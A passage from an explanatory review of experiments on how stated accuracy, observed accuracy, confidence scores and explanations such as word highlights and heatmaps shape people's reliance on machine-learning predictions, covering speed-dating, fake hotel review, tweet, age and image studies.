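All six effects were statistically significant, but they were small and mostly disappeared after the feedback. Before the feedback, people who had read a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% followed the model more than those who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. People given no figure behaved much like those who had read a mediocre one. After the feedback, no two groups differed significantly in agreement, and the few remaining differences in switching were mostly between the 60% group and the 90% and 95% groups. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer,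 which half the participants could earn, made no significant difference.

The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the other two measures. People rated their trust for both halves at the end of the experiment, so the feedback may have influenced how they remembered their trust in the first half.

The second experiment used 757 new participants, stated accuracies of 60% and 90%, and more extreme observed accuracy. The model predicted 11 of the first 20 dates correctly (55%) for some participants and all 20 for others. Before participants saw these results, the higher stated accuracy raised agreement and switching in both groups, and it still did after a perfect score. After a score of 55%, Yin and colleagues no longer detected a difference between people who had read 60% and people who had read 90% (p = 0.51 for both agreement and switching).

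Neither experiment could measure the effect of observed accuracy directly, because a model with a different score had to make different predictions. In the third experiment, all 1,042 participants saw the same predictions in the second half. The predictions differed only in the first half, where the model scored 55%, 80% or 100%. Higher observed accuracy increased agreement, switching and self-rated trust, whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Stated accuracy still had an effect, even after the model scored 55%. Yin and colleagues think they found this effect here but not in the second experiment because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

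### Comparing the model with oneself

In the first experiment, agreement with the model rose after the feedback in all ten groups (five accuracy conditions, each with and without a bonus). It rose even among people who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it get 80% right. If people had mainly been comparing the model's results with the accuracy its makers stated, those participants should have trusted it less.

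Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model with themselves instead. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model in the first half, so almost everyone learned that it was better at the task than they were. To check whether people compared their own score with the model's stated or observed accuracy, the researchers looked at the 176 people whose score fell between the two. For example, someone who had read that the model was 60% accurate and scored 70% themselves did better than its stated accuracy but worse than its observed accuracy. The switch fractions of these 176 people rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, which fits a comparison with observed accuracy, although the rise was not significant in the two smallest groups.

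One exception was that people who were told the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55%, and scored even lower themselves did not follow it significantly more afterwards. The gap between stated and observed accuracy may have cancelled out the effect of seeing the model outperform them.

This analysis was exploratory, and the first two experiments had no group that continued without feedback, so people may have followed the model more because they grew tired or used to it. The screen also showed both scores together, so agreement could have risen because people saw that the model had done well or that they had done poorly. The third experiment removes some of the doubt because its participants judged the same dates, but the model's accuracy varied between them.

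Comparing scores is a sensible way to decide whether to use a model at all, and Yin and colleagues recommend that people first try a task alone to find out how good they are at it. Based on this comparison, nearly all participants should have switched to the model's prediction whenever they disagreed with it, unless they could spot its errors. But in the first experiment, the average switch fraction was below 60% in every group.

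It is also unclear how people would respond to a model less accurate than they are, since so few participants outperformed the model. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, point out that most studies of AI advice share this limitation.

### How much 20 cases should count

A model with a true accuracy of 90% will get 16 or fewer out of 20 predictions right about 13% of the time, so that result would not be unusual. If its true accuracy is 95%, the probability is about 1.6%, which is low enough to raise suspicion. The 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 92% for 16 correct out of 20, and about 87% to 92% for 450 correct out of 500.

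If the 20 dates and the 500 held-out cases come from the same population, the best estimate of a model's accuracy pools them. This gives 450 + 16 correct out of 520, or 89.6%, for a model with a stated accuracy of 90%, and 300 + 16 out of 520, or 60.8%, for a model with a stated accuracy of 60%. The estimates for the two models began 30 points apart and should still be almost 29 points apart after the feedback.

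People changed their behaviour far more than that. Eta squared grows with the square of the differences between groups, so a fall from 6.1% to 1.4% means that the differences in switching roughly halved, relative to the spread between individuals. Seeing 20 new cases should halve the influence of a stated accuracy only if that accuracy was itself measured on about 20 cases. The conversion is rough because it assumes that people switch in proportion to how accurate they believe the model is. Participants also knew only that the data set was "large", so they could not have weighted the two sources exactly. Still, they seem to have treated a test on 500 cases as about as informative as the 20 they had just seen.

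Pooling is right only if the new cases resemble the test data, and often they don't. A model tested on students may do worse on divorced people in their fifties, and a spam filter tested on last year's mail may miss this year's tricks. The 500 cases are then weak evidence of the model's accuracy in its new setting, and 20 local cases can be better evidence. Yin and colleagues think it is good for people to give weight to their own observations when the mismatch is large.

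The user's difficulty is that they have to judge from the same 20 cases whether there is a mismatch. Suppose someone begins with a 5% suspicion that the stated figure doesn't apply, and thinks that in that event the true accuracy could equally well be anything from 50% to 100%. By Bayes' rule, their suspicion after seeing the results should be

$$\frac{0.05 \times L_{\text{other}}}{0.05 \times L_{\text{other}} + 0.95 \times L_{\text{stated}}}$$

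where L_stated is the probability of exactly that result if the stated figure holds, and L_other is its probability if the figure does not apply. For a stated accuracy of 90% and 16 correct out of 20, the two probabilities are 0.090 and 0.095, so the suspicion stays at about 5%. For 11 correct out of 20 they are 0.00005 and 0.064, and the suspicion jumps to 98%.

The same calculation gives an estimate of the model's accuracy for each combination of stated figure and result.

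| Stated accuracy | Correct out of 20 | Chance of a result at least this extreme if the figure holds | Reasonable estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11 | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 11 | 0.006% | 61% |
| 60% | 16 | 5% | 62% |
| 90% | 16 | 13% | 89% |
| 95% | 16 | 1.6% | 90% |
| 60% | 20 | 0.004% | 95% |
| 90% | 20 | 12% | 90% |

After seeing the model get 11 of 20 predictions right, people who had been told it was 60% accurate and people who had been told 90% should hold nearly the same view of its accuracy. It was therefore rational to discard the stated figure in the second experiment, where the two groups behaved alike. In the third experiment, people told 50% should end up estimating the model's accuracy at about 50%, and people told 90% at about 61%. The stated figure should therefore still have a modest effect, which is what the experiment found.

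People did worse with the other two results. They gave the stated accuracy too little weight after the model got 16 out of 20 right, and too much after it got 20 out of 20. A model with 60% accuracy gets 20 out of 20 about once in 27,000 tries, so people who had read 60% should have disregarded that figure and followed the model at least as much as people who had read 90%. They still switched to the model's predictions significantly less. They may have attributed the perfect score to luck, or people who had read 90% may have kept up a habit of following the model from the first half.

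### Adding a confidence score to each prediction

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and showed a confidence score next to every prediction. The eight groups differed in the model's stated accuracy (60% or 90%), its actual accuracy on the first 20 dates (55% or 95%), and its confidence scores, which were all low (0.5 to 0.8) or all high (0.8 to 1). After each date, participants also estimated how likely the model's prediction was to be right.

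The researchers express effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effects reported here are from the second half, when everyone saw the same predictions and knew how the model had done in the first half.

| | High against low confidence | Stated 90% against 60% | Observed 95% against 55% |
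|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the predictions are correct | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement | no clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switch fraction | no clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-rated trust | no clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

Confidence had the largest effect on how likely people thought the predictions were to be correct, but no clear effect on how often they switched to them. The first half showed much the same pattern. Among people whose model was scoring 55%, high confidence raised the estimated chance that a prediction was correct by 7.2 percentage points (d = 0.72), while a stated accuracy of 90% raised it by 2.7 points (d = 0.26). The stated accuracy also raised the switch fraction by 5.5 points (d = 0.17). Confidence had a similar estimated effect on switching, but the interval included zero (d = 0.15, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.31).

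Rechkemmer and Yin offer several explanations. People may regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as only the model's estimate. They may also have anchored on the confidence score. The interface showed it as a number between 0 and 1, described as the chance that the prediction was correct, and then asked for a number on the same scale with almost the same meaning. If they did anchor on it, the large effect on belief partly reflects people copying a number from the screen.

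Their third explanation is that people switch to the model's prediction only when their belief in it passes some threshold. Someone who switches at 75% will keep their own answer whether the score raises their belief to 60% or 67%. The threshold could also be below both values, in which case they would switch either way. Participants working alone were right on only 54% of the first 20 dates, so a participant who was realistic about their own accuracy had reason to follow the model whether the score was 0.65 or 0.9.

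Each participant saw only low scores or only high ones, so the experiment tested whether a generally more confident model persuades people more, not whether people follow one model more on its confident predictions than on its less confident ones. The scores clearly correlated with correctness for only one of the four models behind the experiment (r = 0.64, against 0.18 to 0.28 for the others). In the second half, where the model was right 80% of the time, low scores understated its accuracy and high scores mostly overstated it. Ignoring the scores may therefore have done people little harm.

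A higher stated accuracy increased switching and self-rated trust only when the model went on to score 95%, or 19 out of 20. By the calculation above, the stated figure should hardly have mattered after that score, because people who had read 60% should have estimated the model's accuracy at about 88%, and people who had read 90% at about 90%. People in the second experiment of Yin and colleagues, a separate sample, were also reluctant to give up a low stated figure after excellent results.

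Every participant saw an accuracy figure, so Rechkemmer and Yin could not compare the effects of confidence scores with and without one. They suggest that an accuracy figure reduces the influence of confidence scores, based on a comparison with earlier experiments in which confidence was the only indicator and did affect reliance. The experiments show that a stated accuracy figure has a modest effect on reliance and that the model's observed results have a larger one. No participant in any of these experiments saw an explanation of a prediction, so the experiments cannot show whether an explanation would strengthen those effects, weaken them or make no difference. A test of the combination would need a group that sees only the accuracy figure.

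Neither study separated people's responses to right and wrong predictions, so neither measured overreliance or underreliance. In the second half of Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, the model was right on 80% of the dates and participants on their own were right on 63%. Following the model more would probably have improved people's answers, but that depends on which predictions they followed.

### Stated accuracy on other tasks

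*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of stating an AI's accuracy in a lie-detection task. The 545 participants read five transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. After guessing who was truthful, participants saw the guesses of an AI that was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, and could submit the AI's guesses instead of their own. Half of the participants also learned how many the AI had got right.

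| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy not shown | Switched, accuracy shown |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% of transcripts | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

These are shares of all transcripts, so they run lower than switch fractions, which count only disagreements. Showing the AI's accuracy significantly reduced switching to the two weaker AIs but made no significant difference for the best one. Bhattacharya and colleagues explained this by people's expectations. Participants who saw no figure guessed on average that the AI had got about three out of five right, so a figure of 60% added no new information. This agrees with the first speed-dating experiment, where people without a figure behaved like people who had read 60% or 70%. In both studies, a stated accuracy changed behaviour when it was far from what people already assumed.

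Showing the accuracy figure also protected people from a poor model. The 20% accurate AI lowered their accuracy by five percentage points from their first guesses when the figure was hidden, but not when it was shown. The 60% accurate AI raised accuracy by about ten points with or without the figure, but only to 46% or 48%, when copying all of its guesses would have given 60%. People in that group were right on about 37% of the transcripts on their own, yet rated their guesses about 60% likely to be correct. They evidently saw little reason to defer to an AI they considered no better than themselves.

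A reasonable person should rely completely on the stated figure here, because it described the same five transcripts they were judging, so doubts about sample size or differences between test and use did not arise. The remaining underreliance must have another cause, and overconfidence in one's own judgement is a good candidate. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found in a fact-checking experiment that people responded too little to AI predictions, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. He and Buijsman suspect the same cause for their finding that explaining stated accuracy did not produce appropriate reliance in loan decisions. If overconfidence is the cause here too, seeing their own score on the speed-dating feedback screen may have increased participants' reliance as much as seeing the model's score.

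### Learning from results one at a time

The speed-dating participants gave 20 cases too much weight relative to the stated accuracy, but people can also give observed results too little weight. In Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people worked with a simulated AI on ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants were not told these accuracy rates, but after every question they saw the correct answer and then estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

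Biswas and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes:

$$\text{change in belief} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{previous belief}}{S_0 + t}$$

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and S₀ measures how firmly the person held their initial belief, as a number of imagined earlier cases. The researchers worked out S₀ by asking people beforehand how one right or wrong answer would change their belief. Someone who starts at 60% with an S₀ of 10 should move up by 0.4/11, or 3.6 points, after a first correct answer. On average, people moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have under the rule.

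The two benchmarks differ, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the speed-dating results. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study started with only a vague belief, which a few results should have changed considerably, while the speed-dating participants started with a figure based on hundreds of cases, which 20 more should barely have changed. People in both studies may have adjusted their beliefs by a moderate amount without sufficiently considering how much evidence they were based on. They would then change a weak belief too little and a well-founded one too much. No experiment here tested this explanation directly. The format of the feedback may also matter, since one study showed a single summary score and the other showed results one by one.

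Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next, even though its accuracy on grammar was no guide to its accuracy on pictures. People whose final estimate on one task was ten points higher began the next with an estimate about three points higher. Believing the AI was accurate made people more likely to let it answer, and feeling confident in themselves made them less likely to, much as the comparison between self and model in the speed-dating data would suggest.

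How people interpret a record of results also depends on who they think produced it. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures, and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Some read that the sequences came from an AI's stock-market predictions, others that they came from a human forecaster or dice. A higher past success rate raised expectations most for the human, less for the AI, and least for the dice. Observed accuracy may therefore influence people somewhat less when the adviser is a machine rather than a person, at least with such a short record.

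These experiments all lasted about an hour or less, and Yin and colleagues wondered how long people would take to notice that a model was less accurate than its makers had stated. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used a decision aid in their daily work. The statistical model that best predicted the drivers' trust at the end of the study contained only two factors: how the tool displayed its uncertainty and how accurate its estimate had seemed on the first day. If first impressions last that long, chance will mislead some users of good models. About one user in 14 will see a 90% accurate model get at least three of its first ten predictions wrong.

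## Fake hotel reviews and whether an accuracy statement can replace an explanation

The speed-dating experiments tested accuracy figures without explanations. Lai and Tan (2018) compared the two directly in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. They asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones and gave each group a different kind of help from a model.

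The 1,600 reviews describe 20 hotels in Chicago. Half come from TripAdvisor, and the other half are fakes that online workers wrote about stays they had imagined. The model is a linear classifier, which ignores word order and gives every word a weight, positive if the word is more typical of fake reviews and negative if it is more typical of genuine ones. It adds up the weights of the words in a review and labels the review based on the total. Lai and Tan trained it on 80% of the reviews, and it classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly.

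### From no help to the model's prediction

Each group had 80 people. They practised on three reviews, seeing the right answer after each, and then judged 20 held-out reviews, earning 5 cents per review plus 2 cents for each correct answer.

| What people saw with the review | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one | 54.4% |
| The ten most heavily weighted words, highlighted in one shade | 55.9% |
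| The same ten words, darker for heavier weights (a heatmap) | 57.6% |
| The model's prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and ten words highlighted at random | 69.3% |
| Prediction and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| *Model alone* | *87.0%* |

Without help, people did no better than guessing. Explanations without a prediction improved on that slightly, though the improvement from showing similar reviews was not statistically significant. Highlighted words had the same colour whether they pointed to a fake or a genuine review, because showing the direction would have given away the prediction. A reader could see that "my" mattered but not whether it pointed to a fake. One participant worked out that it did from a fake practice review full of highlighted "my"s, and Lai and Tan suspect that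 the highlights might not have helped without the practice reviews.

Showing the prediction helped more, and adding either a heatmap or the accuracy statement improved results further. Participants' accuracy was similar with the heatmap (72.5%) and the accuracy statement (74.6%). Lai and Tan suggest that designers may prefer the heatmap because it influences people less forcefully than a claim of strong performance, leaving them more control over the decision.

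### Informing people or persuading them

A heatmap could raise accuracy by informing people, so that they follow correct predictions more often without a similar increase for wrong ones. It could also raise accuracy by persuading people to follow the model more often whether it is right or wrong. Lai and Tan report how often people followed correct and wrong predictions, which makes it possible to tell these effects apart.

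| Shown with the prediction | Correct predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Human accuracy | Accuracy if people had chosen at random which predictions to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.1% | 60.0% | 61.9% | 60.7% |
| Random highlights | 74.5% | 65.9% | 69.3% | 67.3% |
| Similar reviews | 75.5% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 68.4% |
| Heatmap | 79.4% | 74.1% | 72.5% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy statement (87%) | 81.1% | 69.8% | 74.6% | 71.9% |

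The heatmap made people follow the model more often, by 14.3 percentage points when its prediction was correct and 14.1 points when it was wrong, as would be expected if it persuaded people regardless of whether the model was right. The last column is calculated from each group's overall rate of following. The heatmap raised the figure in that column by 10.5 points and human accuracy by 10.6 points, so practically the whole benefit came from following an 87% accurate model more often.

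The accuracy statement also worked mainly by persuading people to follow the model more often, which accounts for about 11 of the 12.7 points it added. The rest came from a wider gap between how often people followed correct and wrong predictions, which was 11.3 points with the statement and 5.3 with the heatmap. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and likewise found that the two groups lost about the same amount by relying on the model too little or too much, but that people shown the accuracy statement could better tell when to follow it.

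It is hard to see why they could, because the same sentence appeared with every review. Perhaps the heatmap made mistakes harder to notice by drawing attention to the words that had misled the model. The difference may also be due to chance. The model was wrong in only about 210 of each group's 1,600 judgements, so by a rough calculation the six-point difference between the two gaps has a standard error of almost five points.

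Lai and Tan conclude that people can find valuable information in the heatmap's real weights, because people followed 78.7% of predictions with the heatmap and 73.4% with random highlights, a significant difference. But compared with random highlights, the real ones led people to follow correct predictions 4.9 percentage points more often and wrong predictions 8.2 points more often. People could evidently tell real highlights from random ones and found the real ones more convincing, but this didn't help them catch the model's errors.

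Newer experiments have found similar effects with explanations written in ordinary sentences. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding such explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by two to four points, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a large experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers from a language model.

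### Accuracy statements that were false

Lai and Tan also told some groups that the model was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, though its predictions had not changed. Two more groups saw the low figures with an explanation of what they meant, such as "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times".

| Statement shown with the prediction | Predictions followed | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 61.9% |
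| 50%, explained as 5 out of 10 | 66.8% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 70.1% |
| 60%, explained as 6 out of 10 | 74.3% | 69.6% |
| 60% | 76.9% | 72.7% |
| 70% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| 87% | 79.6% | 74.6% |

People who read that the model was 50% accurate followed it ten percentage points more often than people who read no figure, even though a model that is right half the time on a choice between two answers is no better than a coin flip. Raising the figure to 87% added only another five points, so about two-thirds of the statement's effect came from a number that gave people no reason to follow the model. Random highlights likewise produced nine of the heatmap's fourteen points.

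Explaining what "50%" meant removed most of the effect. People who read the explained version did not follow the model significantly more than people who read no accuracy statement. Lai and Tan connect this with older findings that people reason better about counts than about percentages. This may also help explain why their result differs from the lie-detection study of Bhattacharya and colleagues, where a low accuracy made people switch to the AI's answers less often. Participants in that study saw accuracy as a count of how many of five transcripts the AI had got right.

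### When persuasion helps

In this task, people benefited from being persuaded to follow the model. Someone who is right 51% of the time alone should accept every prediction from a model that is 87% accurate, and even the group with the accuracy statement scored 12 points lower than it would have by doing so. The heatmap increased overreliance from 60% to 74%, but because few predictions were wrong, this lowered accuracy by less than two points, while following more of the correct predictions raised it by more than twelve.

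The same display would not have helped people using a worse model. By the formula for final accuracy, raising both rates of following by 14 points leaves accuracy unchanged if the model is right half the time, and lowers it by almost three points if the model is right 40% of the time. The display would not warn users of this, because random highlights and a stated accuracy of 50% also made people follow the model more.

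This weakens the argument that the heatmap is better because it leaves people more control. People followed the model almost equally often with either aid, and if highlights sway them without helping them spot errors, they have hardly more control than if a number sways them. A true accuracy figure at least gives them a good reason to follow the model in general. It is also quick to read, and the group that saw it finished in 8.3 minutes on average, the fastest of the nine groups in the main experiment. The accuracy statement could replace this explanation if the goal is to get people to follow a good model more often, but neither did much to help them decide which predictions to reject.

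### Teaching people to read the highlights

Lai and Tan thought the explanations might have helped so little because nobody had taught people what they meant. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested this with the same reviews and a linear classifier that was 86% accurate. The title refers to the classifier treating the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review, apparently because people who invent a hotel stay name the city instead of particular places in it.

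The researchers wrote two kinds of tutorial. One listed six guidelines. For example, fake reviews contain more superlatives and say more about things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation, while genuine reviews say more about the rooms and location. The other tutorial presented ten reviews in turn. People guessed whether each was fake, then saw the answer, the model's prediction and the important words, now colored red if typical of fake reviews and green if typical of genuine ones. The researchers compared three methods of choosing the ten reviews and also tested a tutorial that combined guidelines and examples.

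In the first of three experiments, each with 480 people, participants had no help after the tutorial. Accuracy was 54.6% without a tutorial and 58% to 61% with one. Only the guidelines and the randomly chosen examples improved accuracy significantly, so the more careful methods of choosing examples brought no visible benefit. Participants liked the combined tutorial best, and 90% called it useful, but they were no more accurate with it than with guidelines alone.

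Everyone in the second experiment took the combined tutorial and then received one of six levels of help. The figures for how often they followed the model come from Lai (2022), *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making*.

| Help after the tutorial | Human accuracy | Correct predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | | |
| Highlights in one colour | 57.8% | | |
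| Red and green highlights | 70.7% | | |
| Red and green highlights, prediction | 72.3% | 77.5% | 61.1% |
| The same, with guidelines available | 70.5% | 76.4% | 65.8% |
| The same, with guidelines and a statement of 86% accuracy | 74.0% | 80.7% | 70.5% |

Even after the tutorial, people who saw the one-colour highlights were right only 57.8% of the time. That was no better than trained people without any help, and about the same as the untrained people who saw a heatmap in the earlier study.

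Red and green highlights raised people's accuracy by ten points, and adding the prediction or anything else brought no further significant gain. Lai and colleagues take this as good news for human control, because people did well without seeing a prediction. But some of the gain probably came from people inferring the prediction from the colours, since a review with mostly red words is plainly one that the model classifies as fake. The earlier study had hidden the direction of each word for this reason.

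Training made the coloured highlights more useful. In the third experiment, people who saw the highlights without a prediction were right 64.1% of the time with no tutorial and 72.8% of the time after studying ten examples. Those who took the tutorial may have learned what the words mean or learned to go along with the colours. They also saw the model classify all ten examples correctly, and in the speed-dating experiments, seeing a perfect score was enough to make people follow a model more.

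That experiment also included BERT, a neural network that was 91% accurate, more than the linear classifier, but whose highlights helped people less. People who received training and saw highlights from the better of two methods for extracting BERT's important words were right 64.9% of the time. A more accurate model can therefore provide less helpful explanations, and stating its accuracy doesn't tell users how helpful its explanations are.

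### What the tutorials changed

The best result after a tutorial, 74.0%, was no better than the 74.6% that untrained people reached with a prediction and an accuracy statement. But there is some evidence that training and coloured highlights together helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. People given both, along with the prediction, followed correct predictions 16.4 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 5.3 points for untrained people with a heatmap.

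The colours may explain part of this. A linear classifier's total is close to zero when the evidence is mixed, so users who see red and green words of nearly equal strength can tell that the prediction was close. They can't tell this from highlights in one colour. If people did use the colours this way, the explanation served as a rough confidence score. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two gaps come from separate experiments and the researchers changed both the training and the colours.

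The accuracy statement showed no such benefit. When it was added to the highlights, prediction and guidelines, participants followed correct predictions 4.3 percentage points more often and wrong ones 4.7 points more often. Neither the overall increase in following predictions nor the increase in participants' accuracy was clearly more than chance, but there is no sign that the statement widened the gap between how often they followed correct and wrong predictions, as it seemed to in 2018.

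Many people still didn't understand the highlights after training. In interviews with 16 students, all 12 who had studied examples were confused about why particular words counted as they did. One memorised them: "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." Memorising the words works as long as the reviews come from the same 20 hotels, as they did in every test. But in a review of a New York hotel, a guest who mentions Chicago may be making a specific and genuine comparison. Someone who knew why the word had been a warning sign could overrule the model there, but someone who had only memorised it would repeat the model's mistake.

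## Tweets, faces and image labels with false or meaningless explanations

Random highlights on hotel reviews made people follow the model more often, so a meaningless explanation can make a model more convincing. It could also make the model less convincing if people notice that the explanation is nonsense and conclude that the model is bad too.

The outcome depends on an explanation's fidelity and plausibility, which are easy to confuse. Fidelity is how accurately the explanation represents what drove the model's prediction, and plausibility is how much sense it makes to the reader. If a model recognises dogs by the grass around them, a faithful explanation highlights the grass and looks absurd, even though a false one that highlights the ears would look sensible. Users can judge plausibility, but they usually cannot check fidelity.

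### Offensive tweets

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied both a classifier's accuracy and the fidelity of its explanations. They recruited 327 people to act as social media administrators for a company with a teenage audience, and 286 gave valid responses. Each person labeled 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive, then labeled 15 tweets described as "very similar", each shown with the classifier's verdict. The second set was the same 15 tweets, so the researchers could see which answers people changed.

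The three classifiers had accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3% on held-out tweets. The best was a neural network. For the middle one, the researchers took a linear classifier and set all its word weights to plus or minus one. For the worst, they trained the neural network on reversed labels, so it classified nearly every offensive tweet as harmless and vice versa.

Some participants saw only the predictions. Others also saw about four highlighted words per tweet, either the ones that most influenced the prediction or words picked at random. To check how faithful the highlights were, the researchers gave each classifier only the highlighted words. The classifiers repeated their original predictions on 97% to 100% of tweets with the influential words and on 72% to 77% with the random ones. Guessing would match about half.

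The researchers measured trust with a 19-item questionnaire and by how often people gave up a correct first answer for a wrong verdict.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Self-rated trust | Correct answers given up for wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
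| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |

Every version of a more accurate classifier got a higher trust rating than every version of a less accurate one, and Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than explanations. Participants probably trusted the less accurate classifiers less because they could see the mistakes. Most people can tell whether a tweet is offensive, and the participants had judged the same tweets minutes earlier, so highlighting could not hide the errors of a classifier that got 14 out of 15 tweets wrong.

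The conclusion also depends on the wide range of accuracies. Nobody would release a 3% accurate classifier, since reversing its predictions would make it 97% accurate. Between the two realistic classifiers, fidelity mattered about as much as accuracy. Without highlights, trust was 0.4 points lower for the 76% classifier than for the 97% one. Adding random highlights to the 76% classifier lowered trust by another 0.4 points, while faithful highlights left it unchanged.

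Both kinds of highlights lowered trust in the best classifier, which the researchers attribute to people expecting human-like reasons and finding statistical ones. Yet people who saw its faithful highlights gave up correct answers six times as often as people who saw none. This difference was significant but rests on little data. A 97% accurate classifier makes at most one mistake in 15 tweets, so each rate comes from about 30 people who each faced at most one such choice. The researchers call the results of this measure ambiguous.

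The experiment also didn't test whether people would accept an unfaithful explanation that looks reasonable, because its unfaithful highlights were random words, which often look strange.

### Ages guessed from photographs

People are much worse at judging a stranger's age than at recognising an insult. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 online workers to guess ages from photographs, in most cases showing them a model's estimate. Some also saw a heatmap of the pixels that had supposedly influenced the estimate.

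The age estimates always came from the same model, and only the heatmaps varied. The sound heatmaps came from that model and mostly marked the eyes, nose, mouth and facial lines. A second set came from another model, trained on photographs in which the researchers had linked background brightness to age, and often marked the background. The random heatmaps placed coloured patches around the edge of the picture, whatever it showed.

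| Help | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Model's estimate | 8.4 |
| Estimate and sound heatmap | 8.0 |
| Estimate and background heatmap | 8.5 |
| Estimate and random heatmap | 8.7 |
| Estimate and background heatmap, model's performance hidden | 8.2 |
| Estimate and random heatmap, model's performance hidden | 8.0 |
| *Model alone* | *8.5* |

The estimate helped, but none of the heatmaps made a significant further difference. The experiment had a good chance of detecting differences of a year or more, but could easily have missed an effect of half a year.

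Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance between a person's guess and the model's estimate. People who saw sound heatmaps guessed about 0.4 years closer to the estimate than people who saw the estimate alone, while people who saw either kind of faulty heatmap guessed about 0.5 years further from it. None of these differences was statistically significant. For the random heatmaps, the data are compatible with anything from a slight gain in trust to guesses 1.5 years further from the estimate, which would be a large loss of trust because the usual distance was 3.7 years. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that faulty heatmaps reduce trust in the model, but it doesn't rule this out.

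Participants rated sound heatmaps 5.4 out of 7 for reasonableness and random ones 4.7. Some noticed the problem but went along with the model anyway. One wrote that the model did a poor job of recognising features but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

Most groups that saw the model's estimates had also read a description of its performance. Chu and colleagues suspected that the description was helping to maintain trust in the model, so they hid it from two groups with faulty heatmaps and expected the heatmaps to do more harm. Hiding it had no significant effect on error or trust. Errors were slightly smaller without it, and the researchers speculate that the description may have reminded people that the model was fallible. Because both groups had faulty heatmaps, the experiment can't show how the description affects people who see sound explanations or none.

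### Cats, dogs and boxes in the wrong place

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) asked people how often they thought the model was right, which neither of these experiments did. They used a task in which anyone can check the answer. In a laboratory, 60 students looked at 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier, which labeled either 38 (95%) or 28 (70%) of them correctly.

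One group saw only the labels. Another also saw red boxes over features such as ears, eyes, snouts and paws, and a third saw boxes over the background or a nondescript patch of fur. The researchers drew the boxes by hand, tested them on 14 people, and revised or dropped any box that too few people judged as intended.

The students then looked at 50 new photographs, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the classifier would get each one right. Finally, they estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

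Students who had seen the meaningless boxes underestimated the classifier at both levels of accuracy. They predicted significantly fewer correct labels than either other group, and their final estimates were significantly lower than those of students who had seen no boxes. The kind of explanation accounted for 29% of the variation in how far the students' predictions missed the true accuracy, and 13% for their final estimates. These effects are large, but their exact sizes are uncertain because each condition had only ten students. Students who had seen meaningful boxes did not perceive the classifier as more accurate than students who had seen no boxes did.

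Nourani and colleagues infer that understanding a system's logic matters more for trust than its past results do, but their analysis doesn't establish this. They analysed the gap between perceived and observed accuracy, so they had subtracted the 25-point difference between the two classifiers before comparing the effect of accuracy with that of the boxes.

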